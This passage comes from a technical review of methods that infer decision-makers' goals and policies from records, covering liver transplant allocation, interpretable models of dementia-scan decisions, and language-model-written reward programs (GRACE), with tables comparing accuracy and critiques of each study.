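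Hüyük and colleagues find these trends "perfectly consistent" with the history. They attribute the first rise to MELD and the decline to exception points, which give priority to patients whose laboratory values understate the danger they are in, such as those with liver cancer. They link the second rise to a 2015 cap on exception points.

### How much the match with MELD proves

The first rise is a useful check because the ranking formula changed in 2002, and a method that missed such a large change would be no use to an auditor. Passing this check doesn't show that the method can detect subtle, unannounced changes, for which an auditor would need it most.

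It is also unclear whose priorities the method found. *Changing Dynamics in Liver Allocation* describes how national rules set patients' priority throughout this period, first by hospitalization and waiting time, then by the Child-Turcotte-Pugh score, and from 2002 by MELD. Who received each liver depended both on these rules and on whether doctors and patients accepted the offer. The switch to MELD would therefore have made INR more important in 2002 even if no doctor had changed their mind about it.

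The details fit less well than the overall trend. According to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, the score that MELD replaced already included bilirubin and prothrombin time, the clotting test behind INR. Only creatinine was new among MELD's three values. This may help explain why bilirubin gained no importance until 2008, which Hüyük and colleagues attribute to its smaller weight in the formula and to patients becoming sicker. But it makes the result for INR harder to explain, because a feature already in the official score should not have been among the least important in 2000.

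One possible reason is that the eight features omit waiting time, which the researchers say elsewhere in the paper was the dominant factor before MELD. The model had to fit the early decisions using only those eight features. The importance measure adds to the problem because its shares always sum to 1, so they don't measure how much the eight features mattered overall.

The rise from 2015 has at least two possible causes. The network capped exception points in 2015 and added sodium to the MELD score in 2016, and a smooth curve can't separate two events a year apart. There were also so many other policy events that most turning points will fall near one. The *Liver Timeline* from HRSA, the US agency responsible for the transplant network, lists a first points system in 1987, expert recommendations in 1999 and a federal rule in 2000, all before MELD.

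Hüyük and colleagues warn that investigators should know the relevant dates beforehand, and that running the method and then looking for explanations of whatever trends appear would not be a valid use of it. The rise after 2002 meets this standard, since anyone could have predicted it, but their explanation for bilirubin's delay does not.

It would help to test how well the model predicts decisions. An investigator could fit it to decisions up to the end of 2005, predict those of January 2006, and move forward a month at a time. The paper considers a test of prediction impossible on real data because withholding decisions would distort the inferred path, but this test would withhold only later decisions. A simpler check should also be possible with the full data, which cover about 1,200 transplants a year. An investigator could estimate eight weights separately for each year and see whether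 the same trends appear.

### Seven simulated doctors

To measure accuracy, the researchers simulated doctors whose beliefs they knew. They took real patients and organs from the record, obtained "true" weights by regressing survival time on the eight features, and had seven simulated agents make 500 decisions each. The error below is the sum of the absolute errors in the eight weights, averaged over all decisions.

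| Agent | How its weights change | One fixed reward | Five intervals with estimated change points | Bayesian version | Random-walk version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Knows the true weights throughout | 0.252 | 0.272 | 0.120 | 0.201 |
| Sampling | Bayesian learner, draws weights from its belief | 0.206 | 0.334 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Optimistic | Bayesian learner, favours uncertain options | 0.241 | 0.280 | 0.121 | 0.152 |
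| Greedy | Bayesian learner, never explores on purpose | 0.248 | 0.277 | 0.120 | 0.149 |
| Stepping | Equal weights, then the true ones from halfway | 0.262 | 0.294 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| Linear | Moves steadily from equal to true weights | 0.165 | 0.282 | 0.153 | 0.134 |
| Regressing | Reaches the true weights halfway, then returns to equal ones | 0.154 | 0.278 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

For all seven agents, including the six that changed, fitting one fixed reward gave lower errors than dividing the data into five intervals and fitting a reward to each. Ten intervals gave higher errors than five, and fitting a separate reward to each decision gave errors above 1.1. With five intervals, each estimate uses about 100 choices and none from the neighbouring intervals. For the last three agents, assuming equal weights throughout would have given an error of 0.238, which is also lower than the errors from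 the intervals.

One of the two new versions has the lowest error in every row, but for the first four agents, its advantage over the fixed reward could be due to chance because the fixed reward's errors varied so much over the five runs. The assumption of a fixed reward is correct for the stationary agent, so the high average error there probably comes from a few runs in which the sampling went badly.

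The random-walk version improved most clearly on the stepping agent, where it cut the error from 0.262 to 0.150. The gain was small for the linear agent and within the noise for the regressing one. These two agents change too little for a method to gain much by tracking them. Their true weights are only 0.477 away from equal weights, so a fixed estimate halfway between the two would have an average error of 0.119 for both agents, which is lower than any error in their rows.

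The random-walk version also predicted the first four agents' choices less accurately than the fixed reward did. Its accuracy matters more than the Bayesian version's because it produced the curves for INR and creatinine.

Another simulation imitated a sudden change of guidelines. For the first third of 2,500 decisions, the agent considered only waiting time. It then followed MELD for a third and returned to waiting time for the rest. The fixed reward had an error of 1.158, compared with 0.308 for the random-walk version and 0.310 for the change-point method with five intervals. The last two are tied, given their margins of error of 0.024 and 0.032, although Hüyük and colleagues count the result as a win over change-point detection. They also didn't try the change-point method with three intervals, the true number.

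T-REX, which assumes that later behaviour is better, failed completely to recover the true weights. Its errors were between 1.43 and 1.48, about three times as large as those from assuming equal weights. The assumption doesn't work here because patients arrive at random, whatever the doctor has learned. Suppose a beginner picks one of two patients at random, and years later, as a perfect expert, picks the better of two others. The beginner's patient is the best of the three patients involved a third of the time. So even with the largest possible gap in skill, a third of comparisons are in the wrong order, and between neighbouring decisions nearly half are. If patients also become sicker over the years, T-REX can learn to reward sickness.

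### Learning from the outcomes of offers

The same research group took another approach to liver transplants, using records that include outcomes. In *Inverse Online Learning*, Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022) study a transplant centre's decisions to accept or reject each liver offered to one of its patients. They assume that doctors accept when they think a transplant will help, and they infer how large the doctors think the benefit is. This is the perceived treatment effect, where "treatment effect" is the statistical term for the benefit of an intervention.

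Their model has a "memory", a list of numbers that a neural network updates after each case using the patient's features, the decision and the outcome. Another network turns the memory into weights $\omega_t$. The perceived benefit for a patient with features $x_t$ is $\tau_t = \omega_t \cdot x_t$, and the probability of acceptance is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\tau_t - b))},$$

where the model learns the threshold $b$ and the consistency $a$. The memory contains nothing about the current case, so the model can't look up the decision that it is supposed to predict, as PRISM's network may have done with the mice.

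This update rule is far more flexible than Bayes' rule. It allows for doctors who overreact to a recent death or never arrive at the truth. In the fitted model, a bad outcome after a rejected offer reduced the chance of another rejection more than a good outcome did.

A drawback of the model is that it rules out exploration. Under the model, doctors who accept an unusual liver must have expected it to help that patient. In inverse contextual bandits, the same choice could come from uncertainty. Chan and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that a doctor who knowingly chose the worse option would be acting maliciously. This argument is too strong, since doctors can be unsure which option is worse, and clinical trials exist to find out. But few doctors would knowingly give a patient a worse treatment just to learn from it, so the assumption is reasonable for most decisions.

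The outcomes also enter the memory too early. The main outcome is survival time, which is added right after the decision, even if the patient lives another ten years. Chan and colleagues reply that the strongest signal is usually a death soon after the decision, which doctors would have known about. Doctors in the model can still react to events that haven't happened yet.

On offers held back for testing, the method had an AUC of 0.824. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random accepted offer above a random rejected one. A neural network that assumed a fixed policy scored 0.803, and a linear model scored 0.798. The gain is modest and may not come from tracking how doctors learn. The memory includes a centre's past decisions, so the method could also benefit from capturing differences in how often centres accept offers. Giving the fixed-policy models each centre's usual acceptance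 rate would show how much of the gain remains.

Chan and colleagues find that MELD was the main consideration when it was introduced and that its weight then fell. Hüyük and colleagues find a similar decline in the weight of INR and creatinine later in the decade, but the explanations differ. One is that exception points let some patients bypass the laboratory values, and the other is that doctors no longer wanted to rely on a single score. Both could be true, since one study is about who receives a liver and the other is about which offers doctors accept. Refitting both models without the patients who had exception points would help to separate the two explanations. If the weight of MELD still fell, exception points could not be the whole explanation.

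### Discarding the early years

An observer who wants only the learner's final rule can avoid modelling how it learned. Suffix imitation, the method in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards* (Kong, Zhang and Shen, 2026), discards the first $T$ of $N$ decisions and treats the rest as the work of one expert who makes occasional mistakes. It then looks for the single set of weights that most often ranks the learner's choice first in the remaining data.

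The main assumption is that after decision $T$, the learner picks a wrong option with probability at most $\eta$, which must be below one half in every context. With $d$ features, $K$ options and $L = N - T$ remaining decisions, the expected reward lost per decision by following the recovered weights is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{C}{1-2\eta}\sqrt{\frac{d \log K \log L + \log(1/\delta)}{L}}$$

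for some constant $C$. A later cut-off lowers $\eta$ but leaves fewer decisions. In their main example, the method drops 3,981 of 10,000 decisions ($N^{0.9}$), which raises the square root by about 25 per cent. This is worthwhile if it cuts the error rate from 20 to 10 per cent, because the factor in front then falls from 1.67 to 1.25.

If $T$ grows more slowly than $N$, as $N^{0.9}$ does, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, apart from logarithmic factors. The learner's average loss shrinks at the same rate, even though the learner, unlike the observer, sees the rewards. The proof requires the best option to beat every other by some minimum margin in all contexts. The simulations don't meet this condition, because Kong and colleagues drew the features of up to 200 options at random, which allows near-ties. The result may still hold there, because choosing the wrong one of two near-equal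 options loses little reward.

In these simulations, weights estimated from the whole record were less accurate than the learner's own. The best cut-off gave weights about as accurate as the learner's, but finding it required knowing the true weights. The $N^{0.9}$ rule did poorly on short records and approached the best cut-off's accuracy on long ones.

The liver data show how the method can fail outside a simulation. For 2,500 decisions spread evenly from 1995 to 2020, the rule would discard everything before about 2007. The remaining decisions still don't reflect a single policy, because those years include the cap on exception points and the addition of sodium to MELD. The method would return one set of weights for the whole period, with no sign that anything had changed.

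Two of the three researchers had earlier helped develop *IBCB* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which fits the learner's whole history, including its time as a novice. It does this by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem, and it outperformed several imitation methods on simulated and real data. Kong and colleagues compare suffix imitation only with other cut-offs, so their experiments don't show whether discarding the early data works better than modelling it.

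Observing a learner that settles on the best option has a more basic limit, because the learner may end up making the same choices whether the second-best option is slightly worse or far worse. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study learners whose average loss per decision shrinks to zero. They prove that an observer can find the best option by assuming it is the learner's latest choice, but that no method can guarantee to recover the size of the rewards. Contextual bandits ease this problem if the same weights apply to every patient, because choices between many different patients reveal how doctors weigh INR against creatinine.

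The early data are the most useful to an observer who wants to infer the learner's beliefs. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) study bandits without contexts and infer how much better the learner thinks one option is than another. In one of their models, the learner chooses option $a$ with probability $\Phi((\mu_a - \kappa)/\sigma_a)$, where $\mu_a$ is the learner's estimate of the option's reward, $\sigma_a$ is its uncertainty, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\kappa$ is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. An observer who knows the probabilities can invert the formula to recover the differences between the estimates.

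Suppose two options each have an uncertainty of 1. If the learner picks the worse one 16 per cent of the time, the perceived difference between them is 1.99. An observer who mistakes 16 per cent for 17 still gets 1.91. If the learner picks it only 0.1 per cent of the time, the difference is 6.18, and the same error of one percentage point gives 4.58. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the learner is still trying both options. The observer must also estimate the learner's choice probabilities in each of those rounds, which is difficult with transplant records because each liver goes to only one patient.

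## Diagnosing dementia: policies a clinician can read

A doctor who suspects dementia has to judge how likely it is from symptoms and test results. Because the doctor can't observe the disease directly, the problem is partially observable, and a sensible choice can depend on the patient's whole history. A recurrent network can condense that history into a list of numbers and use them to predict the doctor's next action, but people can't interpret the numbers.

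In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) look for a policy that uses the history but that a doctor can still read. They first presented their method, INTERPOLE, in 2021, and two later methods compete with it.

### Beliefs and boundaries

INTERPOLE splits each decision into two parts. The doctor holds a belief $b$, which gives a probability to each possible state of the disease, and updates it after taking action $a_t$ and seeing result $z_t$:

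$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto O(z_t|a_t,s') \sum_s T(s'|s,a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

Here $T$ is the doctor's estimate of how likely the disease is to move from one state to another, and $O$ is the doctor's estimate of how likely each result is in each state. This is Bayes' rule, but these estimates may be wrong.

The second part turns beliefs into actions. Each action $a$ has a point $\mu_a$ in the space of beliefs, and the doctor tends to take the action whose point is nearest:

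$$\pi(a|b) = \frac{\exp(-\eta\,\|b-\mu_a\|^2)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-\eta\,\|b-\mu_{a'}\|^2)}.$$

A larger $\eta$ means more consistent choices. Beliefs equally far from two points form the decision boundary between those two actions.

Suppose a patient is either healthy or ill, with equal odds at first. The test is wrong 40 per cent of the time for both kinds of patient, but the doctor thinks it misses only 20 per cent of ill ones. On the scale of how likely the patient is to be healthy, the point for "test again" is at 0.6, "declare healthy" is at 1 and "declare ill" is at 0. The boundary for declaring the patient healthy is therefore at 0.8. With $\eta = 20$, the visits go like this:

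| Results so far | Doctor's belief that the patient is healthy | Chance that the doctor declares it | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Below 0.01 | 0.50 |
| One negative | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Two negatives | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

This doctor wants to be at least 80 per cent sure but trusts the test too much. An observer who assumed that the doctor knew the true error rates would wrongly conclude that the doctor only wants to be 69 per cent sure. Hüyük and colleagues simulated a doctor with these mistaken error rates. INTERPOLE correctly found that the doctor stopped at about 90 per cent confidence, while a method that first estimated the true error rates gave a figure of about 70 per cent.

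Other patients help separate the two explanations. After one negative and one positive result, a doctor with accurate beliefs is back at 0.5, while this one is at 0.6. But the researchers gave INTERPOLE the doctor's starting belief, $T$ and $\eta$, because its estimates had otherwise mixed up the starting belief and the error rates. Nobody can supply these for real doctors. The fitting procedure, a variant of EM, fits the model to the test results as well as the doctor's actions. This pulls the estimated beliefs towards accurate ones, so it may understate a real doctor's bias.

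A reward function could replace the points, but Hüyük and colleagues show that even one step of the fit would then be at least as hard as solving a full planning problem over beliefs. They also object that a reward describes the whole task, so a reader still has to work out what it implies for a particular patient.

### When doctors order a brain scan

The main test uses data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study. The data cover about 1,600 patients, who typically had three visits six months apart. At each visit, the doctor either orders an MRI scan or doesn't. The observations are a rating of dementia symptoms and, if there was a scan, the size of the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

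Hüyük and colleagues use three states: normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. A belief is a point in a triangle with one state at each corner, and a patient's visits trace a path across it. One patient had no scan at the first two visits, although the fitted policy favoured scanning. A scan at the third visit made impairment nearly certain, which suggests the doctor could have known a year earlier. By this measure, 6.5 per cent of patients had a late diagnosis. Nineteen per cent of scans looked unnecessary, because no result would have changed the fitted belief much.

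These figures depend on the form of the model. With only two actions, the boundary between them is a single straight line across the triangle. A doctor who scans only when unsure would order scans near the middle and none at any corner. No straight line can separate the middle from all three corners, so INTERPOLE can't represent this policy, even though uncertainty is one of the most natural reasons for ordering a test.

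One clinician the researchers consulted raised a more basic objection. International guidelines recommend MRI to exclude other causes of the symptoms, such as ones that need surgery, and MRI detects early dementia poorly. The clinician thought the example patient's worsening symptom score had revealed the impairment and had probably prompted the scan too. INTERPOLE's account, in which the scan settled the diagnosis, would then misdescribe the reasoning even if it predicted every scan correctly. In addition, ADNI is a research study that schedules scans at set visits, so many of the recorded "decisions" may simply follow its timetable.

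### Trees that remember

Doctors already use decision trees, since many clinical guidelines take that form. Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, fit a tree to the doctors' behaviour and let it change with the patient's history. At each branching point, the patient goes right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w \cdot x + c))},$$

where $x$ contains the current observations and a summary of the history. Each end point, or leaf, holds three things: a probability for each action, a prediction of the next observations, and the summary to carry into the next visit.

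During training, the algorithm starts with a small tree, splits one leaf into two, and keeps the split only if the tree then predicts better on patients set aside for this purpose. When no split helps, it refits the whole tree and removes branches that few patients reach. On ADNI, the trees ended up about three levels deep, with 40 per cent fewer parameters than trees of the same depth that weren't grown this way.

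A branching point that weighs many numbers at once isn't readable, so Pace and colleagues simplify the finished tree. They add the history's contribution to the constant and keep only the observation with the largest weight. Suppose a patient goes right when $2x_1 + 0.5x_2 + h - 1$ is positive, where $h$ is the contribution of the history. If $h = 0.4$, the simplified rule is "go right if $x_1$ is above 0.3". If an earlier low scan raises $h$ to 0.8, the threshold falls to 0.1, so milder symptoms send the patient right.

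The simplified rule can disagree with the original. A patient with $h = 0.4$, $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 0.8$ probably goes right under the original rule but left under the simplified one. One version of the simplification reduced accuracy from 77.6 to 74.7 per cent on ADNI and from 79.9 to 75.9 per cent on intensive-care records.

On ADNI, each leaf carries one fixed history summary. If the most probable leaf supplies that summary, as it supplies the predicted action, a tree with eight leaves can lead to only eight different trees at the next visit, and an analyst could print them all.

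Pace and colleagues also use the tree to flag unusual decisions. At 8.4 per cent of visits, the model was at least 90 per cent certain that the doctor would order a scan, but the doctor did not. They suggest these cases may reflect flaws in the doctors' behaviour. But if the model's probabilities are accurate, up to a tenth of such confident predictions should be wrong by chance, so a flag is little more than a reason to look at the patient's file.

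### A new rule for every patient

Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, argue that one policy for all patients has to be either too complicated to read or too simple to be accurate. In their method, CPR, a recurrent network reads the patient's past observations and treatments and writes a small linear rule for the present visit:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{treat})}{P(\text{don't treat})} = c_t + \theta_t \cdot x_t, \qquad (c_t,\theta_t) = g(\text{history}).$$

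Deuschel and colleagues applied the method to antibiotic prescriptions for 4,195 intensive-care patients. Suppose a patient's temperature and creatinine, a marker of kidney trouble, are both one unit above average. If the patient had antibiotics yesterday, the rule might have a constant of 1.5 and weights of 0.4 on temperature and −0.6 on creatinine, which gives a 79 per cent chance of antibiotics today. Without antibiotics yesterday, the constant might be −1.5 and the weights 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 38 per cent. A reader can see from the negative weight that kidney trouble counts against continuing the drug. Deuschel and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, and it makes medical sense because antibiotics can damage the kidneys.

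However, most of the difference between these two rules comes from the constant, which is set by a network that nobody can interpret. The same was true of the fitted rules, where the constant was positive after earlier treatment and negative otherwise. The reason is easy to guess here, because doctors usually continue a course of antibiotics once they have started it, but a subtler influence of the history would stay hidden. Deuschel and colleagues offer a "global" version that adds up a separate contribution from every past observation, but networks still set the weights.

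The three methods explain a doctor's decision to order a scan in different terms. INTERPOLE estimates how sure the doctor was and how far another result would have moved that belief, but a reader can't easily trace the belief back to the patient's symptoms. POETREE shows which threshold the patient crossed. CPR shows how much each current observation counted for this patient, but not why it would count differently for another.

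### Did readability cost accuracy?

All three papers report the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Their scores come from different experiments, so the fair comparison is between models in the same paper:

| Experiment | Model | MRI scans (ADNI) | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPOLE paper | Recurrent network | 0.61 | – |
| | INTERPOLE | 0.60 | – |
| POETREE paper | Recurrent network | 0.59 | 0.67 |
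| | INTERPOLE | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| | POETREE | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| | Tree without history | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| CPR paper | Recurrent network | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| | CPR | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.57 |

These results suggest that readable policies perform about as well as black-box networks. In its own paper, each new method scores at most 0.02 below a black-box network or slightly beats it. POETREE's score of 0.62 is for the full tree, but the simplified tree still scores 0.59, the same as the network.

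The absolute scores are less encouraging. An AUC of 0.60 is a weak basis for telling a doctor that a particular scan came a year late. When Pace and colleagues ran INTERPOLE again on nearly the same patients, it did worse than chance. Plain logistic regression, which has no memory, scored higher on ADNI than either INTERPOLE or POETREE did in any of the papers. Deuschel and colleagues also fitted a separate regression to each combination of circumstances at each visit and got 0.71, almost as good as CPR. That is what one would expect if the scans largely followed a checklist or timetable.

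CPR's large lead over POETREE on antibiotics, 0.14, probably has little to do with its readable form. The black-box network in the CPR paper beats the one in the POETREE paper by 0.16 on almost the same records, so most of the gain must come from something that CPR and its network share. A likely candidate is yesterday's prescription, which both receive as an input and which Deuschel and colleagues note that POETREE doesn't use.

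*How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) supports this reading with an independent comparison of recurrent trees, CPR and simpler models on Alzheimer's disease, rheumatoid arthritis, sepsis and chronic lung disease. The readable models with a learned memory did about as well as black-box ones on all four. Simple models did much worse if they ignored the past, but adding a few hand-picked items, such as the last treatment and whether the patient had ever had a given drug, made them competitive, so an analyst may not need any of the specialized methods. Models with similar average performance still made different kinds of errors at different stages of treatment, which matters to anyone auditing one group of patients.

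### What the clinicians were asked

Matsson and colleagues say that they measured fit and did not try to measure interpretability. The INTERPOLE and POETREE papers did consult clinicians, but only a few.

Hüyük and colleagues showed nine clinicians from four countries one patient's history in several forms. All nine preferred the path across the triangle to a table of results and actions. Seven preferred a decision boundary to a reward function as a description of the policy. If the clinicians had chosen at random, seven or more would have preferred the boundary 9 per cent of the time. Several, however, asked how the method computed the points or what the scale meant. One said the triangle was the clearest picture but had the least actual data, and noted that it puts normal functioning next to dementia, as if patients could skip the stage in between.

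Pace and colleagues asked five British clinicians to score how well they could understand each model, out of ten. A plain tree without history got 9.3, POETREE 8.3, INTERPOLE 7.3 and a recurrent network 0.3. The network was likely to score low because the clinicians saw its memory as rows of eight unexplained decimals. The plain tree was the easiest to understand but near the bottom on accuracy, so choosing between trees with and without a memory does involve a trade-off between readability and accuracy.

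Both surveys measured whether clinicians liked a description, but someone can find a diagram clear and still misread it, or understand a diagram that is wrong. Neither survey asked clinicians to predict the model's choice for a new patient, as in the hypothetical lorry test for learned codes. Another useful test would show doctors the model's account of their own past decisions among false accounts, and see whether they could pick out the model's. People are often poor judges of their own reasons, so failing that test wouldn't prove the model wrong. Still, the comment about the purpose of MRI scans shows that even one informed reader can add a lot.

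### Bias as a parameter

INTERPOLE can show that a doctor trusts a test too much, but it doesn't measure the general tendency. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) lets the investigator specify what the agent *should* want, as the economists did with the tennis players, and ask how its behaviour departs from the ideal.

Their main example has three parameters. Flexibility, $\alpha$, is how readily the doctor departs from a default policy $\tilde\pi$, such as a guideline, when another action is worth more:

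$$\pi(a|b) \propto \tilde\pi(a)\, \exp(\alpha\, Q(b,a)).$$

Optimism, $\beta$, distorts the doctor's picture of the world. If $m$ is one possible account of how the disease and the tests behave, $\tilde\sigma(m)$ is the weight that the evidence supports, and $K(b,a,m)$ is the return the doctor could expect if $m$ were true, then the doctor gives $m$ the weight

$$\sigma(m|b,a) \propto \tilde\sigma(m)\, \exp(\beta\, K(b,a,m)).$$

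A positive $\beta$ favours accounts in which things turn out well, a negative one favours gloomy accounts, and zero is neutral. The third parameter, adaptivity, describes how willing the doctor is to change beliefs after a surprise. (The paper writes all three as reciprocals.)

In a simulation, each test is right 70 per cent of the time and carries a penalty of 1. A correct diagnosis brings a reward of 10, and a wrong one a penalty of 36. A neutral doctor declares a patient ill after three positive results, when the probability of illness is 0.93. Two biased doctors do so after two, when the probability is 0.84. One is too optimistic and overreacts to the evidence. The other reads the evidence correctly but adapts too little and accepts less evidence.

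Ordinary IRL gives almost the same explanation for both doctors. It estimates that a wrong diagnosis is 2.7 times as important as a correct one for the first doctor and 2.6 times for the second, when the true ratio is 3.6. This makes both doctors seem less concerned about mistakes than they are. The new method distinguishes between them, which matters in practice because the first doctor needs better information about the test and the second needs a higher standard of proof.

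This works only because the investigator supplied the right reward. If the hospital valued early diagnosis more than the investigator assumed, the method would report its doctors as biased. On ADNI, Jarrett and colleagues assumed a reward of −1 for a scan and 2.5 for reaching 90 per cent certainty. That reward leaves out the clinician's stated reason for MRI scans, which is to rule out other diseases.

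With this reward, they estimated an optimism of 0.26 for all patients, 0.0017 for carriers of a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's, 0.0011 for women and 0.0004 for patients over 75. They conclude that clinicians are less optimistic about the higher-risk groups, and least of all about the oldest. At 0.26, an account of the world that is better by the price of one scan gets 30 per cent more weight than the evidence supports. The extra weight is only 0.17 per cent at 0.0017 and 0.04 per cent at 0.0004, so clinicians are practically neutral in both cases and the ordering within the higher-risk groups means very little.

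Like Hüyük and colleagues, Jarrett and colleagues offer only an "as-if" description of behaviour. This is reasonable in research but harder to maintain in an audit, where a doctor who reads "overreacts to evidence" will take it as a claim about their judgement.

### From description to advice

Recent work has begun to turn readable descriptions into recommendations. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, studied treatment for rheumatoid arthritis, where patients usually stay on the same drug from visit to visit. An ordinary decision tree splits mostly on the previous drug and repeats the same rules under each one. They instead use one tree to predict whether the doctor switches drugs and another to predict the new drug. Suppose the first tree gives a 20 per cent chance of switching from drug A, and the second gives 40 per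 cent for A, 45 for B and 15 for C. A switch rules out A, so B and C are rescaled to 75 and 25 per cent. The overall prediction is then 80 per cent for A, 15 for B and 5 for C.

The simplest recommendation is then the most common treatment for patients in the same leaf. This makes the advice possible to check, because one can judge a new policy from old records only through patients whose treatment happened to agree with it. If doctors follow the advice half the time at each of five visits, about 49 of 1,565 patients agree with it throughout. If they follow it 80 per cent of the time, about 513 do. In such estimates, the recommended policies did better on average than current practice for both arthritis and sepsis, while the estimates for reinforcement learning policies were too noisy to be of much use.

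The comparison assumes that the record contains everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome. Doctors may avoid the usual drug because a patient looks frail, without recording the frailty. Those patients would do worse on any drug, so the usual treatment would look better than it is. A readable tree helps because a clinician can look at a leaf and name what is missing from the record.

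In some settings, the record doesn't contain the clinicians' decisions. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* models the care of children on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. The 2026 paper's data lacked the times of clinicians' interventions, so it counts a change in a machine setting as an action only if the change exceeds a threshold that physicians chose. A clinician who made the same adjustment in several small steps could appear to have taken no action, and a readable policy learned from those data would reproduce the error.

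Most of these models also assume that the policy, given a patient's history, does not change over time. POETREE's trees are "adaptive" because the rule changes with the patient's history, but two patients with the same history get the same prediction even if their visits are ten years apart and a new guideline came out in between. The models also pool doctors who differ, much as a single reward blends the commuter's two kinds of trip. Adding the date and the hospital as inputs would help, and CPR can take such inputs, as it did with age and sex. The transplant models instead let the weights drift over the years. Ignoring change is especially risky when giving advice, because the most common treatment in the whole record may be one that doctors have since abandoned.

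## Rewards written as computer code

A person who reads a doctor's policy can see what the doctor does but must still infer the doctor's goal. A readable reward would show that goal directly. However, the most powerful fitted rewards are neural networks, which are hard to read, such as the one with 360 million parameters for Google Maps routes. In *GRACE* (2025, revised January 2026), Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues have a language model write the reward as a Python program instead. Earlier systems also used language models to write reward code, but they relied on a description of the task or a score for how well trained agents did it, while GRACE uses demonstrations.

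### Writing, scoring and repairing

In the first phase, the language model reads some expert trajectories and writes a set of candidate programs. An agent that acts at random supplies negative examples. The model can also identify which expert states solve the task, in which case the other expert states become negative examples too.

The second phase is an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters programs and keeps the best. The fitness of a reward $r$ is

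$$f(r) = E_{\text{expert}}[\log D_r(s)] + E_{\text{negative}}[\log(1 - D_r(s))], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{\exp(r(s))}{\exp(r(s)) + \pi(a|s)},$$

where $\pi(a|s)$ is the learner's probability of the action taken. This is the discriminator from AIRL, a relative of GAIL that recovers a reward. A good program makes $D_r$ high for expert states and low for negative ones.

Suppose expert mice on the nine-square grid reach the food in four runs. The food is in the top-left corner in three of them, but the experimenter moves it to the bottom-left for the fourth. The language model's first attempt is:

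```python
def reward(mouse, food):
    if mouse == (0, 0):      # top-left corner
        return 3.0
    return -3.0
```

The expert states are the ends of the four runs. The four negative states come from a mouse that moves at random, so $\pi$ is 0.25. In one of these states, the mouse sits in the top-left corner while the food is elsewhere. The program is wrong about that state and about the end of the fourth run, and its fitness is −1.69.

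To mutate the program, GRACE sends the language model the code, a sample of the states it scored badly and the values it gave them. The model might reply with:

```python
def reward(mouse, food):
    if mouse == food:
        return 3.0
    return -3.0
```

The fitness $f$ rises to −0.19. Programs become parents of the next generation with probability proportional to $\exp(f)$, so the repaired program is about 4.5 times as likely as the original to become a parent. After each generation, only the fittest programs remain.

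The third phase trains an agent with PPO on the best reward and adds its trajectories to the negative examples. This exposes loopholes in the reward, because an agent that exploits one produces negative examples of it. But the agent's successes also count as negatives, so a correct reward starts to look wrong once the agent performs well. The researchers used this phase only for simulated robots.

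### Results in grids, robots and phones

BabyAI is a set of grid tasks with written instructions. GRACE had eight expert trajectories per task, while GAIL had 2,000. The table compares success rates for agents trained on each learned reward and on the true reward.

| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
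| Open a door at a given location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sort two balls by room (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Many tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

GRACE can beat the true reward because the true reward pays only for success, while GRACE's programs also pay for getting closer.

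Sapora and colleagues invented the three tasks marked "new" so that they could not have appeared in the language model's training data. On two of them, the agent learned almost nothing even with the true reward. On the third, an agent trained with GRACE's reward did less than half as well as one trained with the true reward. A single task is weak evidence, but it suggests that the language model's familiarity with BabyAI accounts for some of GRACE's success elsewhere.

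Less also had to be inferred from the demonstrations than in most inverse reinforcement learning. The prompts present trajectories with the goal states already marked, and the published BabyAI program takes the instruction, such as "the red ball", as an input, so it only has to determine what counts as reaching the ball.

For the robots, the scores are average returns:

| Robot | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 200 trajectories | AIRL, 200 trajectories |
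|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE clearly lost on Humanoid, which has by far the longest list of numbers describing its state. The researchers suspect that language models reason poorly about such lists. GAIL scored 4,772 on Humanoid with only ten trajectories, so neural networks win there only when demonstrations are plentiful. On Walker, GRACE's results varied by about 600 points between runs, so the ranking is unreliable.

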